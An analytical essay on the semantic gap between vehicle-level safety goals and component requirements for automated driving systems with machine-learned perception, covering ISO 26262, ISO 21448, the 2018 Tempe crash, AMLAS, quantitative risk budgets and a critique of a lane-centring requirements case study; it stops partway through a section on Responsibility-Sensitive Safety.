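# The semantic gap between system-level safety goals and component-level requirements for autonomous vehicles with learned functions

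## How a safety goal becomes component requirements, and what is lost

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without a human driver. Before an ADS goes on the road, its developers have to show that it is acceptably safe, and the car industry's established method for this uses written requirements. Engineers begin with safety goals, which state the harm the whole vehicle must avoid. From these they derive component requirements, which are testable statements of what each camera, program and brake must do so that the vehicle meets its goals.

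The method works if meeting the component requirements is enough to meet the goals, and if the goals express what people want from the vehicle. It is hard to show that either condition holds. Safety engineers use the term semantic gap for the difference between what they intend a system to do and what its written requirements specify. Every complex product has such a gap, but it widens when there is no driver to compensate for what the specification left out. It is also harder to measure when the vehicle contains learned functions, whose behaviour comes from training data rather than written instructions.

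### The parts of an automated driving system

*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) divides a highly automated driving system into four parts. Sensing components gather raw data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and sometimes from digital maps or roadside transmitters. Understanding components turn those data into a description of where the vehicle is, what else is on the road and where each road user is heading. Decision components choose a driving strategy based on that description and the goal of the trip. Action components carry out the strategy through the brakes, engine and steering.

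Developers most often use learned functions for understanding. Rules that pick out a pedestrian from the pixels in a video frame are very hard to write, but a neural network trained on enough labelled examples can do this well. Rueß and Burton (2022) count perception as part of sensing. They reported in *Safe AI* that neural networks were common there and that planning usually ran on conventional software. Some developers also derived driving strategies by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and reward. Rueß and Burton noted one exception to this division, an experimental Nvidia system with end-to-end control, in which one network covers the path from sensor input to driving command. Such a design has no internal boundary at which an engineer could write a requirement for understanding alone.

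### From hazard to requirement

ISO 26262 is the main safety standard for the electronics of production cars. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) issued the second edition in 2018. The standard developed around cars with drivers, and *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives airbags, stability control and emergency brake assistance as typical applications.

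ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) describes the early steps. Engineers first define the item, meaning the system under study and its boundaries. In the hazard analysis and risk assessment that follows, they list the situations the vehicle can be in and the ways a malfunction could cause harm there. They rate each hazardous event for severity (how bad the injuries would be), exposure (how often the vehicle is in a situation where the event could do harm) and controllability (how well the people involved could avert the harm). *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) explains that these ratings together determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which ranges from A to D, with D the most demanding.

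Engineers write a safety goal for each significant hazardous event. They use the goal to derive functional safety requirements, which describe what the vehicle must do but not which device must do it. Technical safety requirements then assign the work to subsystems and add numerical values, and component requirements specify what each piece of hardware or software must achieve. Each level needs its own evidence, down to tests of individual software units.

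Suppose a company wants an ADS that drives in a city at up to 50 km/h, and the instruction to its engineers is "do not hit pedestrians". A pedestrian struck at that speed may well die, pedestrians are close to the car on almost every trip, and there is no driver to brake at the last moment. All three ratings come out at or near the worst, and the goal gets level D. A much simplified chain could then look like this:

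| Level | Illustrative wording |
|---|---|
| Safety goal | The vehicle shall not collide with a pedestrian (ASIL D). |
| Functional safety requirement | When a pedestrian is in its path, the vehicle shall stop at least 2 m short. |
| Technical safety requirement | Perception shall report a pedestrian in the path at 25 m or more; braking shall begin within 0.5 s and reach 6 m/s². |
| Component requirement | The image classifier shall correctly label pedestrians at 25 m in 99% of test images. |

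The safety goal already leaves out part of what people want from the car. An engineer has to decide whether "pedestrian" includes a person pushing a bicycle, a child on a scooter and a worker kneeling beside a manhole, all of whom a human driver would know to avoid without a definition. The goal also doesn't specify what the car may do to achieve it. A car that brakes hard for everyone near the kerb would hit few pedestrians, but the cars behind would often run into it.

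The functional requirement uses the phrase "in its path", which is true or false only at a given moment. At 50 km/h, with half a second of delay and firm braking, the car needs about 2.8 seconds to stop. Someone walking at 1.5 metres per second covers a little over 4 metres in that time. A person 4 metres from the lane is therefore not in the path when braking would have to begin, but can be in it before the car stops. To meet the safety goal, the system has to predict what people will do, but the requirement does not mention prediction or the fact that people may hurry, hesitate or turn back because of what the car does.

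The technical requirement adds a number that depends on the road surface. The car travels about 7 metres before the brakes act and another 16 while they do, and the 2-metre margin brings the total to 25. If a wet road allows braking at only 4 m/s², the total is 33 metres, and a system that fully meets its requirement brakes too late. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) shows the same kind of dependence more rigorously. The original requirement was that a controller must always request an acceleration that avoids a collision with any object in front. Mathematical analysis showed that this requirement held only if two further requirements were met. The analysis exposed hidden assumptions and helped identify conditions for the operational design domain (ODD), the roads, weather, speeds and traffic in which the system is designed to drive. The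 paper acknowledges that the proofs are only as good as their models and assumptions.

At the component level, a pedestrian becomes a label on an image, and the people who chose and labelled the test images decided what counts as one. A score of 99% does not show whether the misses are scattered at random or are nearly all people in dark coats at night. Because the test uses single images, a classifier could also pass it and still lose track of a walking person from one moment to the next.

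The high ASIL does little about any of these omissions. According to *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026), the level sets how rigorous the analysis, design and verification must be. Level D makes engineers check a requirement more thoroughly, even one that leaves something out. The standard also allows them to divide a demanding requirement between redundant, independent subsystems, each with a lower level. This protects against one subsystem failing, but not when both teams worked from a specification with the same omission.

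### A crash without a fault, and ISO 21448

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test vehicle with an automated driving system under development at Uber struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was crossing the road outside a crosswalk, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's radar first detected her about 5.6 seconds before the impact, Fortune (2019) reported. The system then failed to classify her consistently as a pedestrian, a vehicle or a bicycle, and it predicted her path wrongly. It identified a bicycle moving into the car's path only 1.2 seconds before the impact, which was too late to brake safely, according to the public broadcaster KPBS (2019).

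The investigators wrote that the system design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The reported technical problem was a missing case that any human driver would have taken for granted, rather than a broken sensor or a crashed program. Police had also determined that the operator who was supposed to supervise the car was watching a television show.

ISO 26262 defines functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning behaviour. ISO excludes nominal performance, which is how well a system does its job when nothing is wrong with it. Introducing the companion standard ISO 21448, ISO (2022) says that the older series "assumes that the intended functionality is safe". This is a reasonable starting assumption for an airbag, since engineers know from long experience when an airbag should fire. But a system that has to interpret a street scene can cause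 harm even when every part works as designed, if it perceives the street wrongly, copes badly with a change in the light or makes a decision that other road users do not expect. ISO notes that these causes are especially relevant to machine learning.

ISO 21448 therefore covers functional insufficiencies, which are limits of a function that can cause harm even when nothing has broken. An insufficiency can lie in the specification, as when it omits an uncommon road sign that the system then cannot handle, or in performance, as when a sensor's range is too short. Either kind stays harmless until a triggering condition, a specific circumstance on the road, activates it. ISO gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the highway. The Tempe crash fits this model. The triggering condition was a person crossing away from a crosswalk,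 and the insufficiency was a design that did not account for such people.

In 2019, Burton and colleagues described ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* as focused on driver assistance. The 2022 edition extends to all levels of driving automation and adds activities for the period after release. It requires developers to argue that few unknown triggering conditions remain but, as Burton and McDermid (2023) object in *Closing the gaps*, gives no guidance on setting a numerical criterion for "few". Both this standard and ISO's functional safety series are now under revision. The responsible committee registered a new edition of the former as a project in October 2025, and the vocabulary volume of the series, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1*, was at the working-draft stage in March 2026.

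ISO 21448 defines "intended functionality" as "specified functionality", so under the standard no gap can exist between intention and specification. The standard still addresses the problem as "insufficiency of specification", which engineers recognise by the hazardous behaviour it contributes to. The literature on the semantic gap distinguishes intention from specification, so that one can ask whether a specification matches the intention before anyone is harmed.

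### The semantic gap and its causes

The term "semantic gap" entered the discussion of automated driving in 2015, in a paper on refining requirements. In *How to Reach Complete Safety Requirement Refinement for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bergenhem, Johansson and colleagues argued that the tasks of an automated vehicle are more complex than those of earlier car electronics and that their definition is partly implicit. Engineers would therefore find it harder to show, in each phase of the ISO 26262 lifecycle, that their requirements were complete and correct. Bergenhem and colleagues called this an increasing semantic gap and recommended adding refinement steps and amending ISO 26262 to require them. This remedy suits a gap between one level of requirements and the next, where several short steps can replace a long one.

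Burton and colleagues place the gap higher up, between intended and specified functionality. It arises when the implicit and ambiguous intentions for a system are more diverse than its explicit, concrete specification. Adding steps between a safety goal and a component does not recover an intention that the safety goal left out. In the pedestrian example, careful refinement can find an omission such as the stopping distance on a wet road. But engineers cannot work out from "the vehicle shall not collide with a pedestrian" whether the car should slow down for a group of children on the pavement, because that depends on what people want from the car.

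*Mind the Gaps* traces the gap to three root causes. One is the complexity and unpredictability of the environment. A city street is an open context, which nobody can fully specify in advance, and it keeps changing as new kinds of vehicle appear and people adapt their behaviour to automated cars. Another is the complexity and unpredictability of the system itself. It combines several kinds of sensor because each has weaknesses, and its picture of the street is never complete. In their later account, Burton and McDermid extend this cause to the system's interactions with other technical systems and with people, including bystanders.

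The remaining cause is that decisions move from a human to the system. *Defining Autonomous Functions Using Iterative Hazard Analysis and Requirements Refinement* points out that, with a driver on board, ISO 26262 could treat each function as self-contained, and the driver was responsible for everything outside it. An emergency brake assistant can have a narrow specification because someone else is driving. Without a driver, the specification has to cover every situation, including those with no fully safe option. It also has to cover interpretation, ethical judgement and lawful conduct, which no one previously had to specify for a car.

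Developers can reduce each cause, but with trade-offs. Confining the vehicle to a mapped district or to certain stretches of highway in good weather simplifies the environment but makes the product less useful. Restricting learned functions to narrow tasks and checking them against parallel sensing channels adds components and cost. These measures narrow the gap by limiting what the system or its learned parts must do, but they do not make the intentions easier to write down.

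### Where in development the loss occurs

The definitions in ISO 21448 and the account of uncertainty in *Closing the gaps* point to four places in development where meaning or confidence can be lost. First, the vehicle-level specification may omit something that people expect, as it did with the jaywalking pedestrian. Second, when engineers divide the task among components, a requirement for one part may rest on an unchecked assumption about another, such as that the brakes will always deliver 6 m/s². Third, the finished component may fall short of its requirement in fog or low sun. Fourth, the evidence may be too weak for the claim it supports, because there are too few tests, the reasoning has a gap, or the street has changed since testing. Burton and McDermid call this last problem assurance uncertainty, and they include in it the case where the safety claim is wrong because the specification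 was incomplete.

For conventional parts, poor performance and an incomplete specification are separate problems with separate owners. A radar that fails to reach its specified range has a performance problem, and the meaning of the specification is clear. The two problems are much harder to separate for a learned function because, as Rueß and Burton observe, developers rely on the training data to specify both the relevant operating conditions and the intended output. If a network misses people pushing bicycles, the failure looks the same from outside whether the network performed poorly on a case the data covered or the specification was incomplete because the data never included such people.

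### What learning changes

Machine learning lets developers build a function without specifying it in detail, but the semantic gap remains. A developer who cannot write rules for recognising a pedestrian can instead train a network on a large number of labelled pictures. Burton and colleagues describe the result as a paradox, or a "no free lunch" effect, because the developer must still demonstrate that the learned behaviour matches the intent but has no detailed specification to compare it with.

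Verifying conventional software means checking the program against a written specification. An engineer can find the branch of code that handles a given case and test it, but a trained network has no such branch. *Mind the Gaps* illustrates the difficulty with two successive video frames that a human could not tell apart. In the first, a network gives an 83% probability that part of the picture shows a pedestrian. In the second, it gives the same object a 26% probability of being a pedestrian and a 67% probability of being a road sign. The numbers are illustrative, not measured, but the example shows why a correct answer on one picture is weak evidence about the next. Rueß and Burton add that the search procedures used in training can leave a network wrong even on examples from its own training data, and that its performance on new examples is largely unpredictable.

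Researchers disagree about how much of the problem is due to machine learning. The safety engineer Philip Koopman has said that machine learning "breaks the Vee", the V-shaped process that pairs each level of requirements with a level of tests. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) reply in *What's Really Different with AI?* that much of the difficulty comes from the open context, which affects automated vehicles however their software is made. A hand-written program for city driving also needs a description of everything it may meet. The problems they consider specific to learning are the models' opacity, their sensitivity to small changes in the input, and the question of whether the data set is good enough.

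The Tempe case partly supports them. A programmer can forget jaywalking pedestrians as easily as someone assembling a training set can. But a reviewer can find the programmer's omission in the code or the requirements, whereas an omission from millions of images may come to light only when the network fails. Learning therefore makes the existing semantic gap harder to locate. Standards do not yet bridge this gap. Nolte and colleagues note that ISO/PAS 8800, the guidance for AI in road vehicles, takes system-level requirements as given and does not connect them to the analysis of the learned parts.

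### Five views on what to do

Engineers and researchers disagree about how to deal with the gap, and their proposals fall into five groups:

- Some keep to the written chain and want to refine requirements in more and smaller steps, down to the data and the learned component, until little is lost between one level and the next.
- Others would write safe driving itself as formal rules, with exact conditions on distance, speed and right of way that a computer can check.
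- Advocates of scenario-based demonstration put the whole vehicle through described traffic situations and judge its behaviour against pass criteria, the rules that decide whether it was acceptable.
- Supporters of simulation want to run most of those tests on digital twins, virtual models of a particular vehicle, road or traffic flow that data keep matched to the original.
- The remaining group holds that no body of evidence gathered before release can be complete, and relies on a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence, which developers keep revising as they monitor the fleet on the road.

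## The view that requirements can be refined until the gap is small

Engineers who keep to the written chain of requirements accept that meaning gets lost along it. They hold that the loss happens at particular steps, and that they can make each step short enough to check. At every level, someone writes down the higher requirement, the lower requirements that will replace it, and the facts about the road and the vehicle on which the replacement relies. A reviewer then checks whether the higher requirement must hold whenever the lower requirements are met and the facts are true. The reviewer cannot check a step that goes straight from "shall not collide with a pedestrian" to "99% of test images", because it relies on too many unstated facts.

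Written requirements also have practical uses, although these don't apply to the internals of an end-to-end network. A carmaker can use them to tell a supplier what to build, test a part before the car is built, and work out which part to fix after a failure. If the supplier changes the camera, engineers know which tests to repeat.

Since Bergenhem and colleagues called for more refinement steps in 2015, some supporters of the idea have rewritten the top-level safety goals, and others have written requirements for learned components and their training data.

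### Stating what each part assumes

In the pedestrian example, the technical requirement failed on a wet road because it depended on an unstated assumption that the vehicle could brake at 6 m/s². Contracts make such assumptions explicit. A contract pairs an assumption about a component's surroundings with a guarantee about its behaviour, which the component must meet whenever the assumption holds. When engineers combine components, they check that every assumption is supported by another component's guarantee or by a limit in the ODD. A supplier may later replace a component with one whose contract assumes no more and guarantees no less.

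A contract for perception would replace the fixed 25 metres with a formula. If the car travels at speed v, needs t seconds before its brakes act, then slows at rate a and must stop m metres short, perception has to report the pedestrian at a distance of at least

d = vt + v²/(2a) + m.

This reproduces the 25 metres for a dry road and the 33 for a wet one. Once the dependence is visible, engineers can require perception at 33 metres, exclude wet roads from the ODD, or have the car estimate its grip and slow down. With perception fixed at 25 metres, a car that can brake at only 4 m/s² on a wet road can still stop in time from speeds up to about 42 km/h.

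Learned functions fit this scheme less well. The assumption would have to describe the images on which the network is reliable, and nobody has an exact description of those. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) gives a partial remedy, a step before the network that rejects images that are too dark, too noisy or from a damaged camera. A rejection can put the vehicle into a safe state. The assumption can then exclude such images, but the filter will still pass a sharp, well-lit picture of something that the training data never contained. The guarantee changes too, because it can only be an error rate. To combine several error rates into one for the vehicle, engineers need to know whether the errors tend to occur together.

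### Replacing situation lists with a budget of harm

Careful refinement cannot restore what the top-level safety goals left out. In *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020) therefore proposed a different way to write the goals. Several of them had worked on an earlier method, iterative hazard analysis, which they now judged did not deal effectively with the problem of listing every relevant situation.

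They object to the hazard analysis in ISO 26262 partly because an ADS can meet a virtually infinite number of situations, unless its ODD is very limited, and partly because the standard treats exposure as a given. How often a human-driven car needs to brake hard can be estimated from statistics, but an ADS influences this by how it drives. If its developers set 3 m/s² as the limit for comfortable braking, it will keep enough distance that it rarely needs more than 4 m/s². Rating exposure before designing the driving style is therefore circular, because the rating depends on that style.

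The proposed replacement starts from outcomes. A risk norm sets out consequence classes, such as light injury, severe injury and death, and gives each class a maximum frequency. Engineers then sort all possible incidents into types, such as a collision with a vulnerable road user (a pedestrian or cyclist, for example) at under 10 km/h. Each type contributes to one or more classes, and for every class j the contributions of all n types must stay within the budget:

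f(j,1) + f(j,2) + … + f(j,n) < acceptable frequency of class j.

In an illustration by Warg and colleagues, 70% of those low-speed collisions cause light injuries and 30% moderate ones. Suppose that the norm allows 10 light and 2 moderate injuries per 10 million hours of driving, and that no other incident type contributes. The limit on light injuries would allow about 14 such collisions in that time, but the limit on moderate injuries allows fewer than 7, so the safety goal has to use the lower figure. The goal is then to keep collisions of this type below that frequency. The frequency replaces the ASIL, and it is a single limit that covers hardware faults, software faults and inadequate sensing together.

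Engineers can make such a set of goals complete by defining the incident types so that every conceivable incident falls into exactly one. The design's definition of a pedestrian did not cover the woman killed in Tempe, but a collision with her would have counted against the budget for collisions with vulnerable road users wherever she crossed. Engineers would still not have learned from the goal that they needed to plan for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Warg and colleagues acknowledge that they move the analysis of situations from the goals to the design stage, where much of the complexity remains. They also leave the choice of acceptable incident frequencies to society, customers and the state of the art. Incidents that the car causes between other road users, a likely result of overcautious braking, are harder to define.

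The budget must also hold when it is divided among components. Warg and colleagues point out that if several independent channels detect pedestrians, each can have a target modest enough that ISO 26262 would class it as "QM" (quality management), below the lowest ASIL. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) uses case studies to warn that perception deficiencies in QM-rated components can have critical consequences for safety. Low individual targets are safe only if the channels seldom miss the same person at the same time.

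*Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) divides requirements more elaborately. It uses a model of collision severity to limit how wrong perception may be about an object's state, and a Bayesian model to limit errors about whether the object exists. It then divides these limits among components using the Shapley value, a game theory formula that assigns each contributor the average effect of adding it, taken over every order in which the contributors could be added.

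### From a stop sign to a data set

At the lower end of the chain, developers need requirements that they can train a network to meet. In 2021, *The missing link* reviewed existing argument patterns for learned components and found no general approach that connected them with requirements for the whole system. The best-known attempt to supply one is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a process from the University of York. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages. Developers set out the component's role and its allocated safety requirements, translate these into requirements for machine learning, derive requirements for the data, train the model, verify it on fresh data and check it again inside the vehicle. Each stage produces part of the safety case, and a failure at one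 stage can send developers back to an earlier one.

The road-vehicle counterpart is ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO published in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO must turn into a full standard or withdraw within six years. According to Hawkins, it requires developers to trace each refined AI safety requirement to an allocated requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of a functional insufficiency. Developers must also justify that the refined requirements are adequate and report any part of the input space in which the system does not meet them. Nolte and colleagues object that the specification offers no specific method for the tracing.

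Paterson and colleagues and Hawkins both use the example of a camera system that must recognise stop signs. The vehicle-level analysis sets how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. Dividing this by the number of signs on such a journey gives the permitted chance of missing any one of them. The camera sees each sign in many frames, so engineers can work out how many detections the car needs to stop comfortably. The component must detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres, and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position. For the network's developers, this becomes a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a score that combines how many signs the network finds, how many of its detections are right and how well its boxes overlap with the labelled ones.

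The arithmetic used to derive the per-frame requirement is sensible, but the step from there to a precision score is much weaker. Paterson and colleagues write of detecting "any stop sign" in 95% of frames, which can be read as a requirement for each sign. The precision score is an average over images and does not account for which images show the same sign. If 20 signs appear in equally many frames, a network that always detects 19 of them and never detects the other has detected a sign in 95% of frames, but the car drives through one junction in 20 without stopping.

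The justification proposed for the 0.90 is also backwards. Safety requires that any box placed too far away to meet the 1.2-metre limit also fails the precision score. Both documents would show only the converse, that a box whose overlap is too poor for the score also violates the limit.

Even the wording of a requirement can make it ambiguous. Paterson and colleagues require the probability of reporting a stop sign where there is none to be less than 1% in each frame. Hawkins requires the component to "not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". He surely means the same, but a supplier could read this as permission to report false signs in up to 99% of frames.

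Refining the data requirements quickly adds work. Hawkins lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare angle, and three each of ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs, and asks for samples of each viable combination, of which there are up to 1,728. His data set has about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign, or about 1,200 per type, so even if the images were spread evenly, each type would lack images for some combinations. Developers fill the gaps with synthetic rain, fog and glare, and then have to show that these resemble real conditions.

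### The lane-centring case

*Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) acknowledges that AMLAS does not explain in detail how to write the requirements for a learned component. *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) then tries to write such requirements, using numbers throughout.

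The system keeps a car in the centre of its lane on a US highway. A learned detector finds the lane markings in camera images, a tracker estimates how far the car is from the centre, and a controller steers. The car is 1.8 metres wide, the lane is 3.7 metres wide, and the speed is a constant 31 metres per second (about 112 km/h). Overtaking and other manoeuvres are out of scope, so the case excludes nearly everything that involves other people's reactions.

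A conventional requirement would be that the detector reports the lane positions whenever markings are visible. Shahbeigi and colleagues replace this with a template that has places for the context, the quantity to measure, its limit, the number of frames, the permitted probability of failure and the confidence. This resembles a contract, with the context as the assumption. The resulting chain, in shortened form, is:

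| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | Stay within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception | No error above 0.66 m in lateral position for more than 143 consecutive frames, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Perception | No extrapolation from earlier markings for longer than 0.94 s |
| Learned model | Accuracy of at least 0.889 |
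| Learned model | Recall above 0.910 and precision above 0.995 |
| Learned model | Average mean squared error of correct detections below 0.66 m |

Accuracy is the share of classifications that are correct, recall is the share of real markings that the model finds, and precision is the share of reported markings that are real. The perception requirements follow from the physics of the hazard. A centred car has 0.95 metres to spare on each side and takes time to drift that far, so a short error does little harm. Another requirement in the case limits the detector to fewer than 94 consecutive frames without a detection, which matches the 0.94 seconds if the camera takes 100 frames per second. At that rate, 143 frames last 1.43 seconds, during which the car covers 44 metres.

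The per-frame accuracy a detector needs depends on how likely one wrong frame is to follow another. Shahbeigi and colleagues require the probability of failure over the 143 frames to stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. If errors in successive frames were independent, the probability of 143 in a row would be the error rate raised to the power of 143, which would stay below the limit even for a detector that was wrong in 86% of frames. If an error always persisted once it had begun, the error rate itself would have to be below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰.

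Shahbeigi and colleagues choose a case in between. They assume that the probability of error grows by a factor of 1.05 with each frame, and obtain a maximum error rate of 0.027, or an accuracy of 0.973. Multiplying p, 1.05p, 1.05²p and so on over 143 frames reproduces their figure. However, from the 76th frame on, these values exceed 1, so they cannot be probabilities, and the last is more than 27. If they are capped at 1, the same assumption permits an error rate of 0.24.

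| Assumption about successive errors | Highest permitted error rate |
|---|---|
| Independent | 86% |
| Growing by 5% per frame, up to certainty | 24% |
| Growing by 5% per frame without limit, as in the case study | 2.7% |
| Permanent once begun | 0.00000006% |

The permitted error rate thus varies by a factor of more than a billion, depending on an assumption for which the case study has no measurements. Another question is whether the limit of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ is strict enough, because it applies to 143 frames, while the perception requirement applies to an hour. At 100 frames per second, an hour contains about 2,500 such stretches. If each had a failure probability of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, the total would be about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, about 300 times the rate allowed for perception.

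The final requirement is an accuracy of 0.889, which allows four times as many errors as 0.973. Shahbeigi and colleagues say they balanced the stricter figure against "architectural mitigations and offline validation results", but they show no calculation. The tracker can bridge short gaps in detection, so some relaxation may be right. They leave the full derivations to later work, so for now an engineer who traces 0.889 upwards can only find that it rests on their judgement.

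Shahbeigi and colleagues derive the limits on recall and precision from the stricter error rate of 2.7% and a rule that the detector may report nothing in at most 79.8% of frames. The 79.8% figure results from treating 94 successive frames as independent, so the derivation combines two incompatible assumptions about the same detector. The limits also don't guarantee the 2.7% error rate, since a detector that just meets them is wrong 9.4% of the time on a highway with markings in every frame.

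The last requirement limits a mean squared error, which is measured in square metres, to 0.66 metres, a figure copied from the perception requirement. Read as 0.66 square metres, the limit permits a typical error of 0.81 metres, more than the 0.66 metres allowed for perception. Even a corrected limit of 0.66² square metres would apply only to the average squared error. A detector that was exact in half the frames and 0.9 metres off in the other half would pass, even if the bad frames were all consecutive. Shahbeigi and colleagues chose the squared error because it penalises large deviations, but it does not measure how long they last.

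A requirement on how long errors persist would match the hazard more closely. Suppose a tenth of frames are wrong, roughly what the accuracy of 0.889 allows. The probability of 143 errors in a row then stays below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ only if the chance that a wrong frame is followed by another is below about 87%. For a detector with a hundredth as many errors, the limit rises only to about 90%. In either case, errors could last no more than around ten frames on average, or a tenth of a second. Low sun or worn paint can cause errors that last much longer, and at this speed 45 metres of missing paint would span all 143 frames.

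Shahbeigi and colleagues limit the number of consecutive frames with failures in their perception requirements. They also state that developers must eliminate failures that are certain to persist, since no probability target can cover them. These conditions on persistence are lost at the last step, where the developer of the network receives an accuracy requirement. A supporter of refinement can fairly reply that a reader could find this fault because the chain of requirements was written down, and that the remedy is a better requirement.

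### The Apollo assessment and the practitioners

How many bad frames a car can tolerate also depends on its planning software. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) searched automatically for perception errors in simulated drives with Apollo, the open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. In one drive, Apollo detected a pedestrian and planned its path accordingly, then lost the pedestrian for a few frames and planned a new path that ignored them. By the time it detected the pedestrian again, it was too late to avoid a collision. A tolerance of 143 frames would be useless here, so no one can write the requirement for a detector without knowing the planner.

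*Safety of Perception System for Automated Driving* (2022), one of the few public attempts to take a complete perception system from hazard analysis to component requirements, also examined Apollo. It assessed version 7.0 for use on 3.4 kilometres of the Dutch highway A270. It described the road, carried out the hazard analysis and set safety goals. It then used fault trees, diagrams that trace an unwanted event back to its possible causes, to turn the goals into 58 component requirements, listed separately for conventional software and learned parts. It found measures in Apollo's design that fulfilled 38 of them.

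This is good evidence that engineers can derive specific requirements for an existing system, and that doing so exposes defects before anyone is hurt. It is weaker evidence about the size of the gap, because judging a design establishes that a measure is present without testing how well it works, and because the 58 requirements cover only perception on a short stretch of one highway.

Practitioners disagree about this view. For *Requirements and Software Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners from five companies between December 2021 and April 2022, recruiting them through open calls to the Swedish car industry and their own contacts. The sample is small and now somewhat old. Seventeen of the 19 discussed breaking down requirements. Some described the classical approach, which goes from a safety goal to a high-level architecture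 and then to smaller and smaller pieces. One argued that function-level requirements could outlast any change of technology, since the function stays the same whether a combustion engine or a battery provides it. Another rejected the approach for automated driving, because it would be "impossible to capture the behavior of autonomous vehicle with requirements".

Most of the difficulties the interviewees reported arise at the same step as in the lane-centring case. They could often work out from a function how accurate the system needed to be, but found it harder to work out what that required of the data and its labels. One said he could estimate the required accuracy from the function but not how precisely people had to label the images, because that depends on how the software works. The developers have to make that translation, and information is easily lost over several translations in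 a row. Another had exact, measurable requirements for image quality, but found that their relation to the performance of a learning algorithm was "not at all linear". A third described clients who sent well-written requirements together with data that made those requirements impossible to meet.

One interviewee said the classical method still works for the conventional parts of the vehicle but is hard to follow for the learned ones, which seems reasonable on this evidence. Another said his company eases the burden on the learned parts by using several algorithms and sensors in parallel, so that they are very unlikely to all miss the same pedestrian and each component gets a target it can reach. Like the budgets of Warg and colleagues, this approach depends on the channels failing at different times, but heavy snow can affect all of them at once.

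### The reply to the charge of incompleteness

Critics of refinement argue that city streets are an open context, so any set of requirements for driving there will be incomplete. Supporters have several answers. Warg and colleagues argue that the safety goals can be complete even if the list of situations is not. One can classify every possible harm without foreseeing how it will come about, just as an insurer can cover all fires without listing their causes.

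Shahbeigi and Hawkins do not try to specify learned components completely, because a concept such as "pedestrian" has no exact definition and people apply even their own definitions inconsistently. In an experiment they cite, participants who labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, agreed with themselves only 81% of the time on average. Shahbeigi and Hawkins instead recommend a partial specification of the properties engineers can define, such as how human limbs connect and move. Monitors in the running vehicle then check for cases the specification does not settle.

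In the process proposed in the lane-centring case, engineers cover the operating conditions step by step. They first write requirements for a simple part of the ODD, such as dry roads in sunshine, then add rain and other conditions until the parts together cover everything relevant to the learned function. They also record what they left out and why. Air temperature, for example, may not matter to a lane detector. If a new condition turns out to matter, they revise the requirements. The interviewees saw their own work similarly, and one called requirements a "current best interpretation" that changes as engineers learn.

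These answers work well against the claim that an incomplete specification is worthless, because a documented exclusion gives a reviewer something to challenge and an engineer can correct a partial specification without starting again. The answers do less to show that the remaining gap is small. A target of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour means one failure in 100 million hours of driving, and no test of a component on a set of images can confirm that. Under AMLAS, developers also look outside the chain of requirements at this point. Paterson and colleagues name two common methods for validating a learned component's requirements, which are expert review and simulation of a system that meets the requirements to observe what happens on the road.

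## The view that safe driving can be written as formal rules

In the pedestrian example, the car had to stop for anyone "in its path", but the requirement did not specify what that person could be expected to do next. Supporters of formal rules think a layer is missing between the safety goal and the components. They would add a mathematical definition of safe behaviour towards other road users, exact enough for a computer to check at any moment whether a car is complying. The definition constrains only how the car moves, so it applies to both learned and hand-written driving strategies.

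### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known definition of this kind is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They give up the goal of avoiding every collision, because a car in the middle of a busy highway cannot stop other cars from steering into it. They also reject proof by test driving, because developers would have to drive about 30 billion miles to show that a car causes at most one death per billion hours, and start again after every change to the planning software. They don't accept simulated miles either, since they consider a simulator as hard to validate as the driving itself.

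Their replacement goal is that the car should never cause an accident. They borrow the standard from the duty of care in tort law, which requires reasonable care from anyone whose actions could harm others, and turn it into five rules:

1. Do not run into anyone from behind.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Give right of way rather than take it. A green light does not entitle a car to hit another that is stuck in the junction.
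4. Take care where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid an accident whenever you can do so without causing another.

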